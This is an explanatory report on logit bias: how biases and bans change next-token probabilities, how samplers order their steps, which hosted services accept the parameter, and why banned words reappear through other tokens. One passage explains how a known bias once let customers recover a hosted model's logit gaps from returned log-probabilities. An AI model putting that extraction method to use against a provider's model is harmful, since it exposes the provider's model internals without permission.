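# Logit bias in language models: how it works at inference time, and what output-level constraints can and cannot enforce

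## What are logits, and where in text generation is a bias added?

Logit bias is a way to control the text a language model generates. Just before software picks the next word or piece of a word, a program adds chosen numbers to the model's scores, called logits, for some of the candidates. A positive number makes a candidate more likely, a negative number makes it less likely, and negative infinity rules it out. The model itself does not change. Developers use logit bias to keep unwanted words out of a text or to encourage wanted ones. They also use a stricter version, which recalculates the numbers at every step, to make output fit a fixed format.

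Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a computational system that predicts the next word from previous words. Given the phrase "So long and thanks for", such a system assigns a high probability to "all" and a low one to "of". Software writes text by running this prediction in a loop, and logit bias acts at one point in that loop. On each pass, the software computes the probabilities, picks a word and adds it to the end of the phrase.

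### One step of generation

The loop works on tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, often with the preceding space attached. Each token has a number in a fixed list called the vocabulary, which in current models commonly has between 50,000 and a few hundred thousand entries. First, a program called a tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens and looks up their numbers. The prompt and the text the loop has produced so far are together called the prefix.

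The network then replaces each token in the prefix with an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The layers use weights, which are learned in training and are the same for every prompt, to compute intermediate results called activations. The activations depend on the prefix, so the network computes new ones as the text grows.

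At the end of the stack stands a single list of internal values for the last position, the final hidden state. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) gives the standard formula for what follows: *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) multiplies the hidden state by a matrix with one row for each vocabulary token. The product is one number per token, and these numbers are the logits. A logit can be positive or negative and has no fixed range, so it is not yet a probability. The softmax function makes the conversion. It raises e to the power of each logit z and divides by the total:

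p(token) = exp(z(token)) / sum of exp(z) over the whole vocabulary

Jurafsky and Martin give an example with only four words. After "So long and thanks for", the logits for "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Adding 5 to all four would multiply every exponential by the same factor, which the division in softmax would cancel. The logit gap, the difference between two tokens' logits, therefore determines how probable one is relative to the other. The gap between "all" and "the" is 0.3, which makes "all" about 1.35 times as probable as "the" (e to the power 0.3).

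A separate piece of software, the sampler, now picks one token. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Jurafsky and Martin find the resulting text generic and often repetitive. Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities, but the many improbable tokens together come up often enough to produce odd sentences. Most systems therefore adjust the draw. Temperature sampling divides all logits by a number called the temperature before softmax. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. Two other common methods, top-k and top-p, discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities reach a chosen total.

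The token that the sampler picks joins the prefix, and the network computes a new set of logits. After "all" joins the phrase, for example, "the" becomes the most likely next token, with a probability of 0.77. Generation ends when the sampler draws a special end-of-text token or the text reaches a length limit. This left-to-right procedure is called autoregressive generation, and the most common language models today all work this way.

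### Where the bias goes in

The bias is added to the logits after the network produces them and before softmax turns them into probabilities. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, write the operation as softmax(ℓ + δ), where ℓ is the list of logits for the current prefix and δ is the bias vector, which has one number for each vocabulary token. In most applications, nearly all of these numbers are zero.

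A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show it. Suppose the model has only "all", "the" and "your", with the same logits as before, and a developer wants less of "all":

| Token | Logit | Probability | Bias | Logit after bias | Probability after bias | Probability with "all" banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.48 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
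| your | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

The bias of −1 exceeds the gap of 0.3, so "the" overtakes "all". The developer changed only one logit, but all three probabilities changed because softmax redistributes the probability "all" lost among the other tokens. Each gains in proportion to its existing probability, so "the" stays a little over twice as probable as "your" in every column.

The −1 in the table is a soft bias, which is any finite bias. Softmax never returns exactly zero for a finite logit, so a soft bias changes a token's odds but leaves the token possible. The last column shows a hard ban, a bias of negative infinity. The exponential of negative infinity is zero, so the token can't be sampled. A mask is a set of hard bans that a program applies at one step to leave only the allowed tokens. The program can compute a different mask for the next step, whereas a fixed bias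 vector adds the same numbers every time.

Commercial interfaces somewhat blur the distinction between a finite bias and a ban. In OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for one of the company's programming interfaces, the `logit_bias` parameter pairs token numbers with values from −100 to 100. Although all of these values are finite, OpenAI says −100 should amount to a ban, and a token with that bias normally has too little probability left to matter.

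Real systems apply several adjustments between the logits and the draw, and their order matters. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, first sets the logit of every token outside an allowed list to negative infinity and excludes forbidden words. It then adds the logit bias, applies penalties for repetition, divides by the temperature, applies top-k or top-p, and draws a token. A bias cannot undo the masking, because negative infinity plus any finite number is still negative infinity. Temperature divides the bias together with the logits, so the same bias has a larger effect at a low temperature. Because top-k and top-p use the adjusted scores, a bias can also move a token into or out of the set they keep.

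Some methods deliberately avoid that last effect. The method in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) selects the shortlist from the original logits, then adds a bias to selected tokens on it. It aims to favour tokens with a certain style without promoting any that the model rates as implausible in context.

vLLM can return the tokens' log-probabilities along with the text. By default, it computes them from the raw logits, before adding the bias, so they reflect the model's own distribution, which may differ considerably from the one the sampler used.

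### What the bias leaves untouched

A logit bias does not alter the model's weights, so the model behaves exactly as before when the next request omits it. It also does not affect other people's requests, even when a server handles many at once. vLLM's *Logits Processors* explains that the software transforms only the rows of scores that belong to requests with the bias turned on.

The bias does not alter the internal values of the current step either, because it is added after the network has computed them. vLLM runs the network to the end, obtains the logits and then calls the sampler, which adds the bias. The bias therefore does not change what the internal values at that step represent about the question, the topic or the likely answer.

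A bias can affect later steps only through the token that is sampled. In the standard procedure, as *N-GRPO* (2026) describes it, software looks up the sampled token's embedding and feeds it to the network as the input for the next step. The probabilities are not passed on, so the network receives no sign that a bias was applied. In the biased example from the table, if the sampler draws "all" despite the bias, the network's next logits are the same as they would have been without it. If the sampler draws "the", the network continues from "So long and thanks for the" and computes the same logits as if a user had typed those words.

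A logit bias affects the model's later computation only through the tokens selected, but the effect can be large. One changed token near the start of an answer alters the prefix for everything after it, and a fixed bias applies again at each step.

### What "preference" means here

Researchers often say that a model prefers one token to another. This report uses the phrase in a purely arithmetical sense, without implying that the model wants anything. The model's preferences are the probabilities that softmax computes from the logits before any bias is added, and the gap between two tokens' logits measures how strongly the model prefers one to the other at a given step.

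Finished text does not reveal whether a tendency came from the model or from a bias added to its logits. Camargo (2026) proves this in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*. If a model gives next-token probabilities P after some prefix, and Q is any set of target probabilities that gives zero to every token the model has ruled out, then adding the logarithm of Q divided by P to each token's logit makes softmax return exactly Q. In the toy vocabulary, biases of about −0.37, −0.07 and 0.73 make all three tokens equally likely. An observer who sees only the output cannot distinguish this biased model from one that gives equal probabilities without a bias.

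Camargo concludes that an auditor who finds a commercial slant in a chatbot's answers, for example, has learned about the whole deployed system and not necessarily about the model inside it. The mathematics is sound, but it applies to a bias that can be recomputed for each prefix. A fixed vector is far more limited, because the values that produce Q after one prefix will generally produce something else after another.

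### Other ways to control a model

Logit bias and masks are output-level controls: they act on the scores that come out of the network. The main alternatives intervene earlier.

- Prompting changes the text that goes in, and through it the internal values, but not the weights.
- Activation steering changes the internal values directly while the model runs, usually by adding a chosen list of numbers at one or more layers.
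- Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, so its effects persist in every later use of the model.

How an intervention influences later text depends on where it is applied. A logit bias can influence it only by changing which tokens come out. Activation steering can do this too, but it also modifies internal values that the network uses again when it processes later tokens, as Zhu and Zhu (2026) point out in *One Token Can Be Enough*. In their experiments on four models and five tasks, steering over a short span, sometimes at a single token, often kept much of the effect of steering throughout the answer. A logit bias added at a single step has no effect on the rest of the text if the sampler draws the same token it would have drawn without the bias.

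Output-level control still has practical advantages. It takes up no room in the prompt, requires no training run and, most importantly, needs little access to the model. Fine-tuning requires a way to update the weights, and activation steering requires access to the network's internal activations. Many organisations can reach a model only through a provider's API, where, as Cohen and colleagues observe, they have to work with the controls the provider exposes. These often include logit bias.

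### From GPT-3 to the present

Many developers first encountered logit bias as a parameter in OpenAI's API for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. One early user was Latitude, the company behind AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which a language model writes the story as the player goes along. In *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, a post written six months into GPT-3's beta, Latitude called the parameter underused and demonstrated it with a question about the capital of France. GPT-3 gave the token for "Paris" a probability of 41 per cent and the next most likely token 13 per cent, a logit gap of about 1.15. A bias of −1 left "Paris" narrowly in front, and a bias of −10 removed it.

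Latitude used logit bias to build a feature that let players list words they did not want in their stories. Some chose "suddenly" because the word tended to come just before their character's death. The game's software searched the vocabulary for tokens that spelled the word, found three versions that differed in capitalisation and spacing, and sent each to GPT-3 with a bias of −100. Latitude used the same mechanism for its safe mode, with its own lists of tokens for different kinds of play.

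The company later withdrew the feature. AI Dungeon's *What happened to Banned Words?* gives two reasons: newer models did not support logit bias, so players' lists had no effect on them, and tokens did not match what players understood by a word. The game offered prompting instead, in the form of written instructions to the model. OpenAI still offers the parameter on some of its models, but warns developers that token IDs differ between models, so a bias list that works for one may affect entirely different tokens in another.

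## How much does a bias of a given size change the next token?

A bias of b on a single token multiplies that token's odds by e^b. A token's odds are the probability that it is chosen divided by the probability that it is not, so a token with a probability of 0.75 has odds of 3. A bias of +1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, +5 by about 148 and +10 by about 22,000. The multiplier is the same for every token, model and prompt, but its effect on the probability depends on how likely the token was to begin with, so the same bias can determine the next token at one step and make no visible difference at another.

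### The formula

Write z(i) for the logit of token i, p(i) for its probability before the bias and b(i) for its bias. Softmax applied to the biased logits gives the new probability p'(i):

p'(i) = exp(z(i) + b(i)) / sum over j of exp(z(j) + b(j))

The exponential of a sum is a product, so exp(z + b) equals exp(z) times e^b. Dividing the top and the bottom by the original softmax total then turns every exp(z) into a probability:

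p'(i) = p(i)e^b(i) / sum over j of p(j)e^b(j)

Because the logits cancel out, anyone who knows a token's original probability can calculate the effect of a bias on it. This is useful because many interfaces report probabilities but not logits. OpenAI's API, for example, returns log-probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position.

If only one token has a bias, the others keep their old weights, which add up to 1 − p. The formula becomes p' = pe^b / (pe^b + 1 − p), and dividing p' by 1 − p' gives the odds rule:

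new odds = e^b × old odds

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so raising one token by 5 has the same effect as lowering all the others by 5. For the same reason, tokens with equal biases keep their relative odds. A developer who gives " yes" and " no" a bias of +100 each will almost always get one of the two, but if " yes" was three times as probable as " no" before the bias, it will still be three times as probable afterward.

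### A worked table

The table applies the odds rule to four starting probabilities. The last column gives ln((1 − p)/p), the bias that would bring a token with starting probability p to a probability of one half.

| Starting probability | −10 | −5 | −1 | +1 | +5 | +10 | Bias needed for one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.31 | 0.985 | 0.9997 | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 | −9.2 |
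| 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.007 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.993 | over 0.9999 | 0 |
| 0.001 | under 0.00001 | under 0.00001 | 0.0004 | 0.003 | 0.13 | 0.96 | +6.9 |
| One in a billion | under 0.00001 | under 0.00001 | under 0.00001 | under 0.00001 | under 0.00001 | 0.00002 | +20.7 |

A bias of +5 raises a token's probability from 0.1 per cent to 13 per cent, but it raises a one-in-a-billion token only to about one in seven million. A token with a probability of 99.99 per cent falls to about 98.5 per cent with a bias of −5 and to about 31 per cent with a bias of −10.

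A bias has the most effect when the model is undecided. The slope of the curve, or the change in probability per unit of bias, is p' × (1 − p'). It peaks at 0.25 when the probability is one half, where a bias of 0.1 changes the token's probability by about 2.5 percentage points. For a token at 0.001, the same bias changes it by about a hundredth of a percentage point. The start of a new sentence usually leaves many options open, while the second half of a long name is often nearly certain once the first half is there.

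Given these figures, some of the advice in software documentation looks optimistic. Aspose's *LogitBias*, a reference page for a commercial programming library, suggests +5 to force a specific token, such as the one that ends a message. But a bias of +5 makes a token near-certain only if its probability was already substantial. OpenAI more carefully warns that the exact effect varies by model, and describes values between −1 and 1 as making selection more or less likely. Biases in that range multiply a token's odds by between about a third and nearly three.

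### When one token overtakes another

For two tokens i and j, the formula gives a simple ratio:

p'(i)/p'(j) = p(i)/p(j) × e^(b(i) − b(j))

If token i trails token j, it overtakes j when its bias exceeds j's by more than the logit gap between them. That gap changes at every step, so a fixed bias of +5 on i alone puts it ahead only at steps where the gap is less than 5.

A token needs a smaller bias to become the most likely next token than to reach a probability of one half. In Latitude's question to GPT-3 about the capital of France, the second most likely token after " Paris" was " par". A bias of +1.15 on " par" would make the two equally likely, at 32 per cent each. To reach one half, " par" would need a bias of about +1.9, because its probability would have to match that of all other tokens combined.

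A positive bias raises a token's probability less when many other tokens receive the same bias. If a hundred tokens each have a probability of 0.001, a bias of +5 on all of them raises their total from 0.1 to 0.94. Each token rises only to about 0.009, compared with 0.13 if it were biased alone, because the boosted tokens have to share the total probability. Methods that bias thousands of tokens at once, such as watermarks and learned bias vectors, depend on this shift in the group total.

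### Greedy decoding

Under random sampling, even a small bias changes how often a token appears. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit, so a bias affects the choice only if it changes which token ranks highest.

Latitude ran its example at a temperature of 0, which in practice means greedy decoding. With a bias of −1 on " Paris", the formula predicts 21 per cent for " Paris" and 18 per cent for " par", and the values GPT-3 returned correspond to 20 and 18 per cent. The bias roughly halved the probability of " Paris", but the answer was still " Paris" because the bias was smaller than its original lead of 1.15 over " par". A user who saw only the text would have concluded that the setting did not work.

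A bias of −10 far exceeded the gap, and GPT-3 began its answer with " par". A bias of −1.2 would have been enough for that choice. Under greedy decoding, the extra bias makes no difference at a given step, though it may matter at other steps where the gap is wider.

To save work, vLLM sorts its logit adjustments by whether they can change the top-scoring token. When every request in a batch uses greedy decoding, it skips filters that only remove improbable tokens, because they leave the top token unchanged. It always applies a logit bias, which can change the top token.

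### Temperature

When the program adds the bias b to a token's logit z before dividing by the temperature T, softmax receives (z + b)/T, and the bias multiplies the token's odds by e^(b/T). At a temperature of 0.5, a bias of +5 multiplies the odds by e^10, the same as a bias of +10 at a temperature of 1.

This does not mean that a low temperature always helps the boosted token, because the division stretches the logit gap as well. Suppose there are only two tokens, with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.999 at a temperature of 1. The gap between them is 6.9. The table shows the probability of the unlikely token:

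| Bias on the unlikely token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| +5 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| +8 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

A bias of 6.9 closes the gap at any temperature. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the token rarer with a bias of +5, which falls short of the gap, and more common with a bias of +8, which exceeds it. As T approaches zero, the probabilities approach 0 or 1, and sampling approaches greedy decoding.

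Applying the temperature before the bias gives z/T + b. The bias keeps its multiplier of e^b, and the temperature rescales only the gap. At a temperature of 0.5, the gap in the example doubles to 13.8, and a bias of +8 no longer closes it. The token's probability is then 0.003, compared with 0.90 when the bias comes first. Two programs with identical settings could therefore produce very different text if they apply the two steps in different orders.

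### The order of operations

The common programs apply the bias early but differ in the steps that follow. vLLM applies the penalties next. For a greedy request, it then picks the top token without applying the temperature. For other requests, it applies the temperature, then a filter called min-p, and then top-k. Min-p removes every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's.

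llama.cpp, another open-source program for running language models, leaves temperature until last. The manual page Debian's *llama-server* lists its default order, in which the penalties come first and temperature comes last. Top-k, top-p and min-p run in that order in between, with several less common filters placed among them. Users can rearrange this list. They cannot move the logit bias, however: in the source code, Debian's *sampling.cpp*, the program puts the bias ahead of everything in the configurable sequence.

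Temperature does not change the ranking of tokens, so top-k keeps the same ones whether it runs before or after temperature. The order does matter for top-p and min-p. A high temperature flattens the probabilities, so more tokens pass these filters if temperature is applied first. If it is applied last, as in llama.cpp, the filters keep the same tokens at every temperature.

llama.cpp's default min-p of 0.05 removes any token less than a twentieth as probable as the most likely token, which means any token more than 3.0 logits behind it. A bias on a token further behind than that affects the draw only if it brings the token within 3.0 logits.

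In the two-token example with llama.cpp's defaults (temperature 0.8, top-p 0.95 and min-p 0.05), a bias below about +4.0 on the unlikely token has no effect, because the filters remove the token before the draw. At +5, the token passes the filters and its final probability is about 0.08. With the same settings, the threshold in vLLM is about +4.6, because vLLM applies temperature before the filters, and dividing by 0.8 widens the gap between the two logits. A bias of +4.2 would make the token appear in about 3 per cent of draws in llama.cpp and in none in vLLM.

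vLLM's own defaults are a temperature of 1 with all of these filters off, in which case the probabilities in the first table hold exactly. Once filters are on, a soft bias can act much like a ban: a moderate negative bias can push the token below the cutoff, and the filter then removes it.

Other programs apply these steps in different orders. *Sampling parameters*, a page in the mistral.rs documentation, lists temperature first, then top-k, then top-p or min-p, and finally the repetition penalties. A penalty applied after the filters can reorder the remaining tokens but cannot restore one the filters removed. If only one token remains, the penalty has no effect, because that token has a probability of 1 whatever its logit.

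Developers who are unsure of the order can inspect the result. According to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, its Transformers library can return the processed score of every vocabulary token just before softmax. vLLM can optionally report probabilities after its adjustments instead of the raw ones. Comparing runs with and without the bias shows its effect at a given step.

### Penalties as biases that depend on the text

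A fixed logit bias does not depend on what the model has already written. According to Aspose, the program adds the same number at each step regardless of how often the token has occurred. Repetition penalties also change logits before the next token is drawn, but they are in effect biases that the program recalculates after every token, based on the text so far.

There are three common versions.

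- A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of every token that has already appeared.
- A frequency penalty subtracts an amount for each appearance, so it grows as the token recurs.
- A repetition penalty rescales the logit of a token that has appeared, usually by dividing it by a number slightly above 1.

The odds rule applies directly to presence and frequency penalties. vLLM accepts values from −2 to 2 for both, as OpenAI does. A presence penalty of 2 is a bias of −2 on every token already used, which cuts each token's odds by about 86 per cent. This noticeably lowers the probability of a token with a middling probability but barely affects a near-certain one. For example, a probability of 0.9999 falls to 0.9993. A frequency penalty of 2 has the same effect after one appearance, but after five it is a bias of −10, which would lower that 0.9999 to 0.31.

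The bias equivalent to a repetition penalty depends on the logit. Dividing by a penalty of 1.2 lowers a logit of 12 to 10, the same as a bias of −2. It lowers a logit of 3 to 2.5, a bias of only −0.5, and leaves a logit of 0 unchanged. Dividing a negative logit would make repetition more likely, since −3 would rise to −2.5. Code comments reproduced in *llm chain llama sys* trace llama.cpp's penalty to the 2019 paper on CTRL, an earlier language model, and mention a fix for negative logits. The usual fix is to multiply negative logits by the penalty, so that −3 becomes −3.6.

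This makes the repetition penalty an exception to the rule that only differences between logits matter. Adding 5 to every logit doesn't by itself change the model's probabilities, but it changes how much the penalty subtracts from each repeated token's logit. The penalty also changes the effect of a logit bias applied before it. If a token has a logit of 7, a bias of +5 raises it to 12, and a repetition penalty of 1.2 then reduces it to 10, so the net gain over the original logit is 3 instead of 5.

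Programs also differ in which text they count. In vLLM, presence and frequency penalties count only the generated text, while the repetition penalty also counts the prompt, so it can apply to a word in the user's question before the model has written anything. According to Debian's documentation, llama.cpp considers the last 64 tokens by default, so a token that last appeared before those 64 counts as new.

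### A constant boost adds up over a whole text

The figures so far concern one step, but software applies a fixed bias at every step. If a token has an unbiased probability of 0.001 at each of 200 steps, regardless of what came before, it would appear 0.2 times on average, and about 82 per cent of texts would not contain it. With a bias of +5, its probability at each step would be 0.13, and it would appear 26 times on average, making up about an eighth of the text.

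A much smaller bias is enough if a word only needs to appear once. Under the same assumption, a bias of +1 gives on average about 0.5 appearances in 200 steps, +2 gives 1.5 and +3 gives 4. A bias of about +1.6 gives an average of one appearance.

Tokens that end the text are especially sensitive to bias, because generation stops the first time one is sampled. If the end-of-text token had a probability of 0.001 at every step, the average output would be 1,000 tokens long. A bias of +5 would cut that average to fewer than eight.

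In real text, most words are nearly impossible at most positions and quite likely at a few, so the assumption of an even spread does not hold. Suppose the same expected total of 0.2 comes from a single step where the token has a probability of 0.2, with negligible chances elsewhere. A bias of +5 raises the probability at that step to 0.97 and leaves the others negligible, so the expected number of occurrences is about 1 instead of 26. For a given expected total without bias, an even spread produces the most occurrences once a positive bias is applied.

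Each generated token also changes the logits for later tokens. A word is usually unlikely to appear twice in a row, which lowers the count. But a word that has already appeared may become more likely later, because the topic has shifted towards it or because the model continues a repetitive pattern. The figure of 26 therefore illustrates how quickly a boost can add up, and developers have to find a suitable bias value by trial.

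In an example on OpenAI's help page for the parameter, a model completes "To reheat the soup, use a" with a bias of +5 on " microwave". The developer wants the word only right after the prompt, but the bias also applies to the rest of the answer. OpenAI recommends a smaller positive value if the model repeats the word too often.

A frequency penalty is another remedy because it weakens the boost each time the token appears. With a bias of +5 and a frequency penalty of 1, the net bias is +5 before the first appearance, +4 after it and zero after the fifth. Under the even-spread assumption, the token would then appear three or four times in 200 steps. But the penalty also applies to every other token, including common words and punctuation that ordinary prose has to repeat.

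## What does banning a token do, and why can the word still appear?

A hard ban on a token stops the sampler from ever picking that token, but the word can still appear in the text because the model can usually write it with other tokens.

### Where the probability goes

When a ban of negative infinity removes a token, the remaining tokens take over its share in proportion to what they already had. If the banned tokens had a combined probability of B, each surviving token i moves to

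p'(i) = p(i) / (1 − B)

In Latitude's question about the capital of France, banning " Paris" would remove 41 per cent of the probability and multiply the probability of every other token by about 1.7. The second most likely token, " par", would rise from 13 to 22 per cent.

Banning a token the model would rarely have chosen changes almost nothing, but the multiplier grows quickly as the banned token's probability approaches 1. If that probability is 0.9999, the ban multiplies all the others by 10,000, so a token that had a probability of 0.00005 now comes up half the time. The sampler is then choosing among tokens to which the model gave almost no probability.

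A bias of −100, which commercial interfaces offer, multiplies a token's odds by e^−100, or about 4 × 10^−44. To have an even chance after that, the token would need log-odds of 100 beforehand. A token with a probability of 0.9999 has log-odds of only 9.2. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps full precision only down to about 10^−38, so some programs will round the result to zero.

The difference between −100 and negative infinity matters when every remaining candidate is banned. Suppose a developer uses a mask to restrict the answer to " yes" and " no" but accidentally bans both in another setting. With negative infinity, every exponential is zero, so softmax divides zero by zero and the program returns an error or invalid values. With −100, the two equal biases cancel, and the model chooses between " yes" and " no" as if neither were banned.

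Some bans work as intended. Microsoft gives the example of a −100 bias on the end-of-text token, which keeps the model writing until it reaches the length limit or another stopping rule applies. Spelling the token out with other tokens does not get around this ban, because only the token itself ends the text.

### Which services accept the parameter

Anyone who runs an open-weight model with vLLM or llama.cpp can ban any token in its vocabulary. Customers of the large hosted services have less control, and the newest models on those services often do not support logit bias.

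OpenAI still documents `logit_bias` in its Chat Completions interface but warns that parameter support differs by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two older models that don't reason this way, were still available in autumn 2026 with no announced shutdown date.

It is less clear whether GPT-6 models accept a logit bias. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says developers must remove the temperature, top-p and log-probability settings from a request whenever reasoning is on, but it does not mention logit bias. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, while GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without it. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through Azure, lists `logit_bias` as unsupported on reasoning models, but its documentation only covers models up to GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra therefore probably does not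 accept a bias. The three models that can run without reasoning might, but developers would have to test them.

Anthropic accepts requests in OpenAI's format for its Claude models. Its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* marks `logit_bias` and the presence and frequency penalties as ignored, and log-probabilities always come back empty. For Gemini, Google Cloud's *Using OpenAI libraries with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* lists both penalties as supported parameters but omits `logit_bias`. Google's service ignores any parameter not listed there.

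In *We need a logit_bias parameter*, a post on Google's forum, O_P asked Google to add logit bias to Gemini because their company was moving products there from OpenAI. The company had used it to ban words and to restrict classification answers to a fixed set of labels. A reply promised to pass the request to the product team.

Because both companies ignore the parameter without returning an error, a team that changes provider could keep sending a ban list that has no effect. A team can test for this by giving an unusual token a bias of +100. If the service applies the bias, the model will produce that token repeatedly.

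### Log-probabilities from before the bias

The log-probabilities that OpenAI returned used to reflect logit bias. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that this had changed on 3 March 2024. The bias still influenced which token the sampler picked, but it no longer showed in the returned log-probabilities.

The change broke the user's method for comparing classification labels. OpenAI returns log-probabilities only for the most likely tokens, so an improbable label may not appear in the list. The user had given every label a bias of +100 to push them all into it. Since equal biases preserve the labels' relative odds, the list then showed how the model ranked them.

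A participant in another thread, *Can We Detect When Logit Bias Affects Output?*, believes OpenAI made the change to stop outsiders from exploring its models' layers and parameters. This is conjecture, but it is plausible because, under the old system, a customer could use a known bias to lift any token into the visible list, then subtract the bias to find the token's logit relative to the others. Repeating this across the vocabulary would reveal every logit gap for a prefix, and these gaps come directly from the network's final matrix.

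Currently, a banned token can appear at the top of the returned list with a probability of 90 per cent even though the sampler will never choose it, so developers have to judge a ban's effect from the generated text. The developer who started the second thread asked GPT-4o mini for a story title at a temperature of 0 and got "Whispers of the Engine Guru". After the developer banned "Engine", with and without a leading space, the title was "Whispers of the Wrench Wizard". A single comparison is good evidence but not proof, because OpenAI does not guarantee identical results for identical requests.

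### Reports that −100 fails

Some users have reported that tokens with a bias of −100 still appear. In one test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a user prompted the model with a pattern of words in square brackets and banned the token for a space followed by an opening bracket. The token still appeared about 40 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1.2. If the service had simply added −100 to the logit, the token would have needed an original lead of nearly 100 over all other tokens combined, which is hard to believe even for a very predictable pattern.

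Other users' explanations were all conjecture. Some suspected that the model had produced a different token that also contained a bracket, though the person who ran the test thought the example's simple format ruled this out. Another suggestion was that the service discards unlikely candidates early to save work. If such a filter ran before the bias was applied and left the bracket as the only candidate, softmax would give it a probability of 1 whatever its bias. A third suggestion was random noise in the calculation. The participant who commented on OpenAI's log-probabilities also suspected that changing other sampling settings often disables the bias, but had not tested this systematically.

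A fault in the service is possible, but developers should first check whether the text came from a token they had not banned, which is much more common.

### One word, many spellings

OpenAI's example discourages the word "time" by banning two tokens, one with a leading space and one without. OpenAI warns that the word can still appear with different capitalisation or as a sequence of other tokens.

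Blocking one word can take four token bans just to cover capitalization and leading spaces. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum about banning a word in GPT-4o mini, xiao.lu listed separate token numbers for "online", " online", "Online" and " Online". Even with all four banned, the model's output still conveyed the same idea in other languages, such as Russian.

The model can also build a word from smaller pieces. A six-letter word such as "online" can be split into consecutive pieces in 32 ways, from the whole word to six single letters. The vocabulary does not contain every possible piece, but tokenizers of the kind OpenAI uses include a token for every byte, the unit in which computers store text, so the model can always write a word letter by letter. To prevent this, a developer would have to ban the letters themselves, which would also make most other words impossible to write.

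Models rarely produce these unusual spellings without a ban, because the tokenizer splits a given text in one standard way and models are trained on text split that way. A ban removes the standard spelling and raises the probability of all the others. If a particular word is very likely in context, the first token of an alternative spelling may be the most likely token left.

Another participant in xiao.lu's thread demonstrated this by asking GPT-4o to say "Hello World" at a temperature of 0. The participant banned the two tokens that normally make up the phrase, "Hello" and " World". GPT-4o replied with "hello, world!", which uses four different tokens. The participant banned those as well. The next reply included "Hello World" with a space after the opening quotation mark, which let the model use the token " Hello", which was not banned.

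The ban was also supposed to prevent the exclamation mark in "Sure thing!", but the model probably used a token that combines the mark with the line breaks after it.

The participant wrote that none of the tokens in the final phrase had been banned, but the token for " World" is in both the ban list and the participant's breakdown of the reply. The bias may have failed, but a simpler explanation is that the breakdown doesn't match the tokens the model generated. The participant probably ran the finished text through a tokenizer, which returns only the standard split. The breakdown has two spaces between the words, and the model could have written these as one double-space token followed by "World" without a space. To check whether a ban worked, a developer needs the tokens the model generated, because splitting the text again can produce different tokens.

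### Fifty-four tokens for a dash

Punctuation can be harder to ban than words. Many readers regard frequent em dashes as a sign of AI-written text. In *squash the em-dash*, sam-paech published a short program to remove them from ChatGPT-4o's output. Its ban list has 54 entries, each with a bias of −100.

The list is so long because tokenizers combine characters that often occur together. Some tokens combine a dash with a space before it, a full stop or closing quotation mark before it, or a line break after it. Others hold rows of up to sixteen dashes. Of the 54 entries, 24 join a dash to the word that follows it, such as "and", "but", "which" or "including". A developer who banned only the plain dash would leave all of these available.

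The list also includes two similar characters, the slightly shorter en dash and the horizontal bar, which the model could otherwise use instead. Banning the en dash also removes it from ranges such as 1914–18, where careful typesetting uses it. The model can still put a hyphen where the dash would have gone.

Even 54 entries do not make an em dash impossible. Computers usually store the character as three bytes, and a model with byte tokens could in principle produce them one at a time. The list blocks the ways the model is likely to produce an em dash. It also fits only one vocabulary, and sam-paech wrote it for a model that OpenAI scheduled to shut down in February 2026.

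### When a ban blocks too much

A ban can also block words that the developer wanted to keep. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a tokenizer might split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning the token "cat" to prevent "catatonic" also blocks the word "cat" and every other word that starts with that token.

Banning "atonic" instead would affect fewer words, but the ban would take effect only after the model had written "cat". The model would then have to continue some other way, even if no other word made sense.

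The problem is worse for phrases because they often start with common words. Paech and colleagues found "one last time" among the most overused phrases in many models. Banning its first token would remove "one" from the entire text.

### Banning only the last step

A more precise method bans a token only when it would complete a forbidden sequence. To block "catatonic", for example, the software stores the sequence "cat", "atonic". After each step, it compares the end of the text with the beginning of every forbidden sequence. If the last token was "cat", it sets the logit of "atonic" to negative infinity for the next step only. The model can still write "cat", and it can use "atonic" in any other context. vLLM's forbidden-word setting works this way.

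Researchers had used related methods in machine translation, often with beam search, which develops several candidate texts side by side and keeps the most probable. Paech and colleagues write that these systems drop any candidate that would contain a forbidden phrase. Efficient versions check many phrases at once by storing them in a trie, a tree in which phrases with the same beginning share a branch. A 2023 study found that translation models under such bans still produced the banned words with small spelling changes or in related forms.

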